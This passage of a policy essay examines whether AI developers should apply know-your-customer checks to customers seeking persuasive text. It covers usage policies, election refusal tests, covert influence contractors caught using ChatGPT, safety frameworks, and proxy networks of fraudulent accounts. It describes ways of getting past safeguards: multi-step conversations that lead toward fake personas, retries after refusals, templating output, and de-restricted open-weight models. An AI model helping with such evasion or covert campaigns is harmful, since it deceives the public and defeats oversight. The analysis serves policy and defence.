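- They may not plant material for search engines or AI systems to find if it misrepresents its origin or independence. Clock Tower X's websites named Israel at the foot of the page, so they might pass. Texts from an unexplained group like Friends for Peace would be harder to defend under the rule on sponsorship.
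- They may not build tools for deceptive campaigns, or market and sell such campaigns as a service. A covert firm that had Claude write its sales brochure would break this rule before it had found a client.

The two developers now treat honest campaigns differently. If a candidate wanted 20,000 personalised texts, each of them accurate, signed by the campaign and marked as written by AI, the request would break OpenAI's rule but apparently not Anthropic's. Anthropic's approach leaves more room for legitimate speech, but it is harder to enforce because Anthropic has to know that a customer has a sponsor before it can tell whether the customer is hiding one. A request for 20,000 texts shows the scale, but a request for one letter in favour of a quarry looks the same whether it comes from a resident or from the quarry's agency.

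Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not bar any industry. A PR firm with a history of covert work can therefore be a customer if its use of Claude complies with the policy. The policy also binds people who reach Claude through a cloud provider, a reseller or another company's app, although Anthropic may see little of what they do. Some government customers can negotiate different restrictions if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate.

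GZERO Media reported that Google and Meta encouraged ad agencies and small companies to use generative AI in their advertising tools for commercial marketing but not for politics. Companies largely write these rules for themselves. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology firms in March 2026 about deceptive election material. His letter could only recommend measures.

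### Identity checks

In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its models through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the models. Someone from the organisation had to show a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe use by a small minority of developers. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, one consultant compared the check to the know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cryptocurrency. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step" and pointed out that criminals can hijack a verified customer's login.

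OpenAI's verification process now requires more than it used to. According to *API Organization Verification*, customers may have to verify a business, a person or both before they can use certain products, features or models. A business gives its legal name, address and, on request, a tax or registration number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these with public records and screen the business for risk. A person shows a physical ID, sometimes with a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. According to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for ID to confirm that they are eligible for the service.

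OpenAI also asks for accurate information about the business's "activities or intended use". This is the closest either company's general checks come to a bank's question about purpose. A PR agency could truthfully answer that it writes and edits text for clients. Under the published requirements, it would not have to name those clients or its owners.

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to verify customers' identities. *Identity verification on Claude* lists three triggers for a check: access to certain capabilities, routine checks on the integrity of the platform, and other safety and compliance measures. Individuals provide a photo ID and perhaps a selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. The page doesn't mention asking about purpose, ownership or clients, and Anthropic promises to collect only the minimum it needs to verify identity.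 That promise protects customers' privacy, but asking customers whom they act for would mean collecting more information.

OpenAI customers who fail the check keep their existing access, whereas a bank must refuse customers it cannot verify. Existing access may be enough for most persuasive work, since an ordinary ChatGPT account can write letters and comments.

These checks would have stopped few of the customers in the cases so far. The freelance writer hired for the quarry campaign has a passport, and a commercial marketing firm can presumably produce its registration papers. People in a country where the developer does not offer its models would have more trouble, and would probably need to borrow or buy someone else's identity. The checks therefore help enforce the rules on where customers may be, but they reveal little about covert work by a lawful company. Both developers vet customers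 more closely for their most sensitive cybersecurity models, but neither has announced anything similar for persuasion.

### Tests of what the models refuse

Developers also train models to refuse forbidden requests, whoever makes them. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of whether the company's models would decline 300 harmful requests about elections, such as attempts to get misinformation, and help with 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time, or all but about one of the 600 requests.

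Results were worse when the test resembled a real influence operation. In simulated conversations that moved step by step towards fake personas or fabricated content, Opus responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 90 percent. Refusals alone cannot keep out a persistent customer, who can try again after each one. If every attempt had an independent 6 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would produce at least one success about 71 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, and repeated attempts may alert the developer.

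In the same round, Anthropic tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure what the models could do, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction. Anthropic has since released more capable models, so these results probably understate what its current models could do without safeguards.

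All these tests depend on the model recognising the harm. If an agency asks for a letter about a football pitch and never mentions that the author is invented, the model has no reason to refuse. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002 percent, or about five, broke the company's election rules. This count could miss requests that look innocent, for the same reason. It also covers only the consumer app, whereas a professional firm might connect its own software to the model.

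### Two influence contractors

Anthropic uses automated classifiers to flag possible violations and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. OpenAI also has investigators. Before the midterm elections, it set up a "war room" to watch for misuse of its products and for models acting on their own (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*). Two of OpenAI's published cases involved contractors that appear to have done influence work for clients.

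Comm&Sense, the marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT to plan and write comments supporting President Marcos, usually of ten words or fewer. It ran five TikTok channels that posted the same videos with different captions, and dozens of other accounts posted the comments under them. On Facebook, it commented on reports from mainstream news outlets.

OpenAI found at least several thousand comments, and none of those it examined got more than nine replies, likes or shares. The users wrote in their prompts that they aimed to flood Facebook's comment sections, which a campaign can partly achieve even if nobody responds. OpenAI placed the operation in the second of six impact categories, meaning that it was active on several platforms but few real people seemed to spread its content. OpenAI believed that the same people tried several times to return after it banned their accounts.

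Staff at the Chinese contractor behind the comments about data centres asked ChatGPT for comic strips on rising power prices and for code to log in to social media accounts automatically. They also had it polish their work reports. One report, about Facebook, discussed building believable personas from everyday posts and keeping backup accounts in case Facebook closed the main ones.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. It records no attempt by the operators to return after OpenAI banned them, but they had already evaded the company's ban on users in China. People who plan backup accounts on Facebook might well do the same at OpenAI, and investigators might not notice.

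In both cases, investigators had more to go on because the customers used the model for paperwork. A sales pitch for five covert TikTok channels is stronger evidence of an influence campaign than a comment praising a president, which any supporter could have written. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which helped to link earlier campaigns to Russia. A more careful contractor could write its reports elsewhere and use the model only for comments. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless operators, and the low engagement they describe may not be typical of undetected campaigns.

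### How the checks compare with a bank's

The banking procedure asks for six steps. For customers who want persuasive text, the two developers' published practice covers them unevenly:

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | The account holder | The account holder |
| Verify the identity | For certain products and models, and occasionally for other users | For certain capabilities and in routine checks |
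| Find the owner or principal | Not among the published requirements | Not among the published requirements |
| Record the purpose | Businesses may have to give their activities or intended use | Not part of the identity check |
| Monitor | Automated detection and investigators | Automated detection and investigators |
| Report suspicions | Publishes selected cases | Publishes selected cases, and shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate" |

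Monitoring is the step AI developers take most seriously. In some ways they do it better than banks, which see payments but not the work the money pays for. They also report some of what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, so the report does not show how many ordinary ones there were.

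AI developers mostly don't ask whom a customer is working for or why, so their investigators have nothing to compare an account's activity against. Bell Pottinger's managers had a contract, and could have used it to see that the Gupta account had changed. An investigator at OpenAI who sees an agency order 500 comments about a president doesn't know whether the agency has declared a political client, a soft drinks company or no client.

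A firm like Comm&Sense could have lied about its clients if asked. But if it had declared only commercial marketing, its first request for comments on Philippine politics would have contradicted that answer and given OpenAI a reason to look at the account before thousands of comments went out.

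## What would a know-your-customer rule for persuasive AI contain?

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require AI companies to ask customers whom they are working for and why, which they mostly don't do now. Its drafters would have to decide which companies must ask, which customers must answer, and who else sees the answers. They could borrow from two proposals for cloud companies, which rent out computing power, although persuasion was a side issue in both.

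### Two proposals for cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require them to collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses. They would have to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is a person who holds at least 25 percent of a customer or exercises substantial control over it. The companies would also report foreign customers who train large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The bureau's examples of such assistance include generating or spreading disinformation.

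The proposal covers computers on which customers can run software they choose. A PR agency with a ChatGPT account runs only what OpenAI offers, so the rule would not cover the agency. ITIF, a technology think tank, argues in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the plan is ineffective and would endanger customers' privacy and make American providers less competitive.

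The department took comments until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The proposal rested on two executive orders. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the one on AI training and foreign resellers. The other, on identity checks, dates from his first term.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) suggested a narrower scheme. Cloud companies would check only the customers who buy enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which only a handful did at the time. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they could find these customers from their own invoices without looking at anybody's data. The companies would identify each customer's directors and owners, ask for a general statement of purpose, and watch for use that didn't match it. Egan and Heim admit that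 a stated purpose is hard to verify.

Invoices would be much less helpful for persuasion. Twenty thousand campaign texts of 50 words each total a million words, and a law firm using a model to summarise contracts could easily buy more than that.

### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Large developers publish frameworks that specify when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. OpenAI's framework originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025. By then its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above medium, so a rating one level higher could have blocked a release.

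OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a different reason. OpenAI tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet all these criteria, but did not specify which it failed. It now relies on its usage rules and misuse investigations instead. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company had removed persuasion even from the list of capabilities it studies in case they become dangerous.

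Google DeepMind (2025) made the opposite decision five months later and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm can reasonably be expected. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It advises against security measures that would substantially hold back innovation, because it expects the harm to develop more slowly than in other areas and society to be able to defend itself. OpenAI likewise argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, so the two companies disagree less about the danger than their decisions suggest.

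The EU has a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with its AI Act. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that signatories must assess. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Signatories must set measurable levels of capability for this risk, even if their own frameworks leave it out. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document on how its practices align with the code.

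According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to a few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter mentions limiting access to "vetted users" only as one example of a possible safeguard and does not explain how to vet them, so a developer could comply without checking any of its customers' clients.

Vetting is further along in cybersecurity, where OpenAI and Anthropic already screen customers for their most sensitive models. OpenAI's framework describes "trust-based access", which limits a model to customers the company trusts not to do severe harm with it. This is manageable because relatively few customers need such a model, and many can presumably document the need, for instance by showing they own the network they want to test. Persuaders don't need a special model and have no equivalent way to document a need. But a persuasion rule could copy the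 basic arrangement of offering everyone an ordinary service and offering more to customers who identify themselves.

### When should the checks apply?

A broad rule would be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. The rule's trigger largely determines how many customers must be checked.

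A rule triggered by measured capability, the obvious choice for anyone who starts from the safety frameworks, would cover nearly every leading model. The measurements also depend heavily on the test. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, telling GPT-5 to use facts nearly halved its persuasive effect, so a threshold between the two results would have covered the model under one instruction but not the other.

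Google DeepMind (2026) measures both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. Training could make a model less inclined to manipulate without making it less able to, so a rule would have to specify which counts. Test questions can also stop testing the intended harm when they are reworded. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, reworded public safety tests and had a person check whether each new version still tested the same harm. Of the four risks in the EU code, manipulation had the questions that failed this check most often. Their index scores how safely models behave, not how persuasive they are, but a regulator writing a fixed test would face the same difficulty.

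A volume trigger is simpler and exempts nearly all ordinary users. But it would cover a charity's appeal to its supporters and miss a single well-placed letter to a minister. Customers could also evade it by splitting their orders between accounts, as bank customers did to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

If political use triggers screening, the rule has to define politics. OpenAI's definition of campaigning would miss the complaints about electricity bills, while FARA's definition of political activity would cover students, campaigners and most opinion writers. Under either definition, the seller would have to read requests to tell which ones are political.

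Paid work for someone else is the trigger closest to what went wrong at Bell Pottinger, in the lobbying for Ukraine and in the fake comments to the FCC. It would apply to the freelance writer in the quarry example even if she wrote only one letter. The text does not show who is paying, so the seller relies on the customer to declare it. A declaration is still useful because a false one gives the seller a clear reason to close the account and could allow prosecutors to bring a charge, as they can for false FARA filings. Limiting the trigger to work that aims to influence officials or a public decision would exclude most advertising copy.

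The best rule would probably cover paid work of this kind at any volume and bulk messaging by anyone. Capability would then matter only for excluding models too weak to justify customer checks.

### Who should ask?

The developer can cut off any customer of its hosted model but may know only the name of a reseller. The agency knows its client but gets paid only if it accepts the work. If the rule bound only agencies, the decision to accept a client would therefore stay with the people who failed to refuse or supervise clients in the past. Developers could not reliably make that decision alone, because they would often have no way to find out who the client is.

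The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with a similar chain by having each American reseller check its own customers. Resellers could adopt the cloud company's procedure instead of writing their own. If a foreign reseller failed to run proper checks, the cloud company would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Under a similar rule for AI, the company that holds the customer's account would ask the questions, and developers would stop supplying resellers and application builders that failed to ask them.

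This brings in many more firms. The bureau estimated that its rule would affect about 25 direct providers. The total could be up to 1,837 companies if every telecommunications reseller in the country also resold cloud services, which the bureau thought unlikely. Many application builders are tiny, and a persuasion rule could exempt most of them by covering only applications that send messages or hold conversations in bulk.

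The bureau's definition of knowledge is also worth copying because it includes the wilful avoidance of facts. Under it, an application builder that deliberately avoided asking whom its customers represented could not plead ignorance. A similar definition might also have changed the outcome for the broadband companies in the FCC case, which escaped liability for lack of "direct knowledge".

### What to ask, and what to do with the answers

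A full set of questions would add the principal and the audience to what a bank asks:

| Question | Possible evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who are you? | A company or charity register, or a person's ID | A lawful firm that does covert work |
| Who owns you? | Names of anyone with 25 percent or in control | Five siblings with 20 percent each |
| Whom is this work for? | The contract, the payer, and the person who approves the text | A principal who works through someone else |
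| What is it for? | A short description of the campaign and its aim | A lie, until the work contradicts it |
| Who will receive it? | The number of recipients and the source of the contact list | People who see the message after others repost it |

Few customers should have to answer all five. Hackers can steal the answers, and courts can demand them. The bureau left national identity numbers out of its proposal because it thought checking them would be unnecessary and unduly burdensome.

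It proposed that cloud companies keep their records for two years after an account closes or was last used. That may be too short for influence work. Mercury and the Podesta Group registered about three years after their Ukrainian work ended, and a supplier could have deleted its records by then. Keeping records for five years would match the time limit for criminal charges under FARA, but it would also put sensitive client lists at risk for longer.

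Reporting suspicious customers is more delicate here than in banking, because a government could learn from the reports which political groups were preparing campaigns against it. The bureau left open whether cloud companies should report warning signs, but it wanted them to state each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. AI sellers could similarly publish how many customers they questioned, refused and cut off, and release individual files only on a court's order. This would give outsiders refusal figures, which PR firms do not provide. Publishing clients' names would turn the rule into another register, with the same confidentiality problems for lawful clients.

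Exemptions should depend on what customers do, not on what kind of organisation they are. A blanket exemption for non-profits would have covered the Brussels centre that acted as a front for Ukraine's governing party. Exempting drafts, research and internal documents would be safer, and would cover much of what honest organisations want from a model.

### Three applicants

A hypothetical scheme illustrates how these choices might fit together. Its limits are only examples. It counts "outgoing messages", meaning texts the customer will send to other people or publish.

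| Tier | Who belongs in it | What the seller asks | Monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | An email address and a means of payment | 100 messages |
| Identified | People and organisations speaking for themselves | Identity, purpose, and any outside funder of the campaign | 20,000 messages |
| Full check | Anyone paid to influence officials or a public decision for someone else, and anyone who needs more than 20,000 messages | All five questions, for every client | Agreed in advance |

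Ashdale Food Bank, a local charity, is about to lose its council grant. It wants 1,500 personalised emails asking its supporters to come to a council meeting. The manager gives the charity's registration number, her own name and a sentence about the campaign, and confirms that nobody outside the charity is paying for it. The seller's software looks up the number in the public register and approves the request within minutes.

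The seller would review the food bank again if it began writing about something unrelated to its declared purpose. Suppose a supermarket gives it £30,000 and a draft in favour of a new store. The supermarket is now paying the food bank to argue its case, so the food bank needs the full check, with the supermarket named as principal. The food bank could still run the campaign.

The second applicant is Harcourt Lane, a London PR agency that wants 400 articles and posts opposing British support for a ban on deep-sea mining. Its client is a consultancy in Singapore, which describes its own client only as "an international investor". Harcourt Lane supplies its registration papers, its owners' names and its contract with the consultancy, but says confidentiality prevents it from naming the investor.

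The seller refuses the mining campaign but leaves the account open for the agency's other, declared clients. Closing the account would hurt those clients and encourage the agency to find a seller that asks no questions. A signed assurance that no government is involved would not change the decision, since the Brussels centre gave its lobbyists the same assurance. Egan and Heim similarly suggest that cloud customers with unclear funding might have to explain it or lose access.

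If Harcourt Lane returns and names a foreign mining ministry as its client, the seller can approve the campaign, because the scheme does not bar foreign clients. The agency then has 28 days to enter the arrangement in Britain's foreign influence register, and the seller sets a date to check for the entry. The seller would reopen the decision if the entry were missing, if a payment came from an unknown company, or if the agency requested posts written as if by invented fishermen.

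Doorstep Text, an American vendor, runs AI conversations with voters for 40 election campaigns. It buys its model through a cloud reseller and expects to hold 250,000 conversations in October. If the model's developer bans chatbots that talk to voters, as OpenAI does, Doorstep's application is rejected. Otherwise, Doorstep must identify itself and its owners, list the 40 campaigns and who pays for each, explain where it got the phone numbers, and show that the first text names the campaign.

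The reseller approves Doorstep on the condition that it asks any new client the same questions and attaches a campaign code to every request it sends to the model. The codes let the reseller see how much each campaign uses the model without learning any voter's name. The reseller can also place a test order in the name of a made-up group to check whether Doorstep's staff ask who is behind the group.

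The approval would be reopened after traffic from an unlisted campaign, complaints about texts from unnamed senders, or a failed test order. The cloud proposal's 30-day deadline would be too long, because Doorstep could finish its October work before losing access. The reseller should be able to suspend one campaign's code the same day while the other 39 campaigns continue.

### Limiting volume without asking for names

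A government could also skip the questions and limit how many outgoing messages an unverified account may produce. This protects people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and whistleblowers, and the seller collects almost nothing about them. With a limit of 100 messages a month, somebody would have needed 85,000 unverified accounts to have a model write the broadband industry's 8.5 million fake comments in one month.

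However, the limit applies to what the model writes, not to what the customer sends. In a single request, a customer could ask for one letter with six blanks and ten phrases to fit each blank, then use ordinary software to combine them into a million different letters.

Live conversations are harder to multiply this way, because the model has to write a new reply each time the other person answers. At the response rate CBS reported, a campaign that texts 100,000 voters would have 1,700 conversations. Ten replies in each would take 17,000 messages, 170 times the limit. A cap would therefore restrict AI most in live conversation, where its advantage over human persuaders is best established.

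A cap does little to stop campaigns aimed at small audiences. The quarry company wanted 300 letters, but 30 might be enough to impress a town council. The freelance writer could produce those 30 on an unverified account without telling anyone who was paying her.

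## Could such a rule be enforced?

Regulators could enforce a know-your-customer rule for persuasive AI against agencies that trade under their own names and resellers that could lose their contracts. They would have almost no power over a state agency that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, as some covert operations already appear to do. Many covert contractors fall between these extremes, and how many would be caught depends on which accounts sellers check and what happens to customers who lie.

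The closest precedent is political advertising on social media, where Facebook has asked advertisers who they are since 2018.

### Political advertisers on Facebook

During the 2016 US election, Russian advertisers on Facebook posed as American activists, and some of them paid in roubles. Facebook responded by requiring political advertisers in the United States to supply an identity document and a confirmed American address. It later extended similar checks to dozens of other countries. Advertisers must also label each political ad and declare who paid for it. Facebook relies mainly on software to find undeclared political ads.

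Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, tested how well this worked. Between July 2020 and February 2021, they collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages that had run at least one political ad. Most political advertisers followed the rule. Of the 4.2 million ads that either the advertiser or Facebook classed as political, Facebook had to catch only 1.7 percent after they started running.

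Facebook did badly with undeclared ads. It caught 32,487 political ones and missed 116,963, so it found 22 percent of them. It also took down an estimated 40,191 ads that were not political, so 45 percent of the undeclared ads it flagged were political.

The number of false alarms is extrapolated from 300 flagged American ads that three of the researchers read and classified. The audit could not include ads that Facebook stopped before they ran, so Facebook's full record is better than 22 percent. But the audit also left out pages that had never declared a political ad or been caught running one, and those may include the most skilful evaders.

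The missed ads all came from pages with a clearly political purpose. Facebook could have caught them by looking at the advertiser instead of the ad, which supports knowing the customer. But it did not act firmly against the advertisers it caught. The worst offenders kept running undeclared ads, even during Facebook's suspension of US political ads after the 2020 election. When Facebook took down an undeclared ad, its public archive recorded that the ad had not named a funder, so the public never learned who had paid. A seller that wants to know the principal therefore has to ask before the work begins.

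The false alarms affected ordinary businesses and health campaigns. About a quarter of the flagged ads in the sample were for commercial products or services. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Facebook also misclassified vaccination notices as political ads, and exempted government health bodies to solve the problem. Community groups advertising vaccine drives were not exempt and could still have lost their ads.

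Later results from Europe were no better. Bouchaud and Liénard (2024), in *Beyond the Guidelines*, estimated that Meta, Facebook's owner, acted on only 7.7 percent of undeclared political ads in 16 EU countries. More than 60 percent of the ads it treated as political fell outside its own definition. The two studies used different data, so they do not prove that enforcement got worse, but the errors were clearly not limited to the early days of enforcement.

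### What Taiwan achieved

Facebook wrote its own political advertising rules and decided how strictly to apply them. Taiwan's government, by contrast, imposed a check on all advertisers and backed it with fines. The best account of what followed is a Reuters article based on internal Meta documents, republished by Carrier Management (2025). The documents mostly concern scams, such as fake investment schemes, rather than politics.

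Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who stayed unverified could cost up to 4.8 percent of its revenue. Based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the loss could have been almost $8 billion, about four times the cost of verification. Meta decided to introduce universal verification only where the law required it.

In 2024 Taiwan demanded that large platforms verify all their advertisers, and told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. Taiwan fined it about $590,000 for four violations in 2025. Governments have rarely punished people for failing to register as lobbyists or foreign agents, so they have seldom tested whether threatening fines this large would get them to comply.

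Taiwan's digital ministry credits stricter regulation with a 96 percent fall in investment scam ads and a 94 percent fall in ads that impersonated people. Identity checks can account for only part of this, because the ministry also scanned ads with its own AI system and set up a portal where citizens could report fraud. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29 percent in the markets that required it, which is useful but leaves most of the ads in place.

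Many of the blocked ads also continued to run elsewhere. Advertisers often choose several countries at once, and when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its systems showed the same ads more often in the others. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way. Its staff concluded that checks in one country would move the harm to other countries unless every country required them.

### Providers abroad

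A national AI rule would be easier to avoid than Taiwan's. Taiwan could threaten Meta because Meta was selling access to people in Taiwan. An AI developer sells to the person who writes the message, who may live in a different country from its readers. A contractor in one country can use a model hosted in a second to write to voters in a third. The third country has the best reason to enforce a KYC rule but may have no power over the contractor or the developer.

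Large developers do business in most rich countries, so any of those countries could threaten them with fines. A small hosting company with no customers in the target country would have little to fear. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on common checks, as banking regulators did, but a single country that declined to join could still host the business.

Regulators could also put some of the duty on the companies that deliver messages. Phone networks, advertising platforms and texting services need access to the audience, so the country where the audience lives can regulate them. A political text message has to cross a local phone network even if its author and the model are both abroad.

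### False and borrowed identities

On 12 June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic an identity rule that the company could not carry out. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

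The government banned foreigners from using the models because it was worried about a way around their safeguards, but the ban became one on all users because nationality was hard to check. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The problem was solved without better identity checks. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and the government then lifted the controls on 30 June.

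Anthropic already asked some users for identity documents, but those checks would not have been enough. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* notes that they applied to few users and that driving licences in most American states do not show citizenship. A workable rule would have to require facts that customers can prove with ordinary documents, and give sellers months to prepare. Even then, sellers could not learn much about foreign influence from passports. If an American consultant works for a foreign ministry, the relevant nationality is the ministry's, which the consultant's passport does not show.

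The order also showed how quickly a developer can cut off a hosted model. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer on the day the order arrived, which would be impossible with a model that people had already downloaded.

Customers who do not qualify for an account can try to get one under another name. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The accounts allegedly had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from proxy services, which resell it without permission.

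According to Anthropic, one such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its clients' requests together. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The previous section's hypothetical limit of 100 outgoing messages a month for each unverified account would not stop a network of this size, because 20,000 accounts could still send two million messages a month.

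Anthropic found these accounts through their behaviour. They sent similar requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and details in the requests pointed to particular laboratories. Afterwards the company tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the fraudsters had used most. Identity checks can therefore make false accounts harder to open, but a seller also has to compare accounts.

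Covert persuasion would be harder to spot this way. The alleged distillation averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account, many of them repetitive. If the several thousand comments in the Philippine case were spread across a large proxy network, each account would make only a handful of requests.

### Resellers and honest-looking agencies

An authorised reseller that depends on one or two popular models would risk losing much of its business if a developer cut it off for failing to check its customers. That threat only works if the developer finds out, and the reseller is paid for every customer it accepts, so it has a reason not to check carefully. The developer would need to inspect samples of the reseller's customer files or place test orders, because the reseller's own assurance would be no more reliable than those Facebook accepted from Cambridge Analytica.

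Unauthorised proxy services already break the developer's terms and have no contract to lose, so a KYC rule would add little to the methods developers now use against them. It might even bring them new customers, both covert ones and honest ones who dislike paperwork. Regulators could instead pursue the people who run these services for fraud, where they can identify them and the local authorities cooperate.

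An agency that gives its real identity, such as Bell Pottinger, causes a different problem. The rule works against such an agency only if it is afraid to lie about its clients. A London agency with an office, employees and other accounts has good reason to be afraid, especially if a false declaration is a criminal offence. A company that two people set up last month has less reason, because it can close and start again under a new name.

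The rule could discourage agencies from returning as new companies by requiring sellers to record the people who run an agency as well as the agency itself. If the same director returned with a new company, the seller would at least see the connection. An agency could defeat that check by hiring a nominee director, who lends a name to a company without running it, but this costs money and adds another person who might reveal the arrangement.

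### Open-weight models

People who download a model and run it themselves have no seller to screen them. In late 2026, the models available this way are only months behind the best commercial ones, so a covert operator who uses one to avoid the rule gives up little capability.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's current score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models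 can complete.

The gap is wider for some skills and on some tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag in cybersecurity. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers may therefore have tuned open-weight models to well-known tests, which would make the models look better than they are.

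None of these studies measured persuasion, which depends on a model's later training as well as its general ability. But the experiments in which AI models beat champion debaters ended in May 2026, and a lag of three to six months puts the best open-weight models level with closed models from June to September. So anyone with suitable computers can probably already download and run a model as persuasive as the ones in those experiments.

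Some covert operations don't need anything so advanced. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network that set up more than 300 websites in 2025, most of them posing as news outlets. The company's analysts think the network generates articles with two versions of Llama 3 that have had their restrictions removed. The model is about the same size as the one that Hackenburg and colleagues said could run on a laptop. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the network's servers.

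The operators used a language model for the routine work of rewriting news stories from other outlets. Of 35 websites aimed at Americans, 29 had published only these rewritten stories, which made the sites look real until the operators needed them. People in Moscow probably prepared the more important stories, including faked interviews with whistleblowers, and sympathetic influencers spread them. A better language model might have improved the rewritten stories, but few readers would have noticed.

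China's police appear to use local models too. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked the model to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the user later returned for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described a much larger effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models, notably Chinese ones. *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* acknowledges that OpenAI could not verify everything in the reports, although the company found posts online with matching hashtags.

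A law against publishing capable models would come too late for the ones already in circulation. It also looks unlikely in the United States. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### What remains for a rule on hosted models

A KYC rule for hosted models would still cover many users of open-weight models. Many customers pay a company to run these models for them, because the largest ones need expensive servers, and the rule could apply to that company as it would to any other seller. Only people who run a model on machines they control would escape the rule completely, but this group could be large because small models need little equipment.

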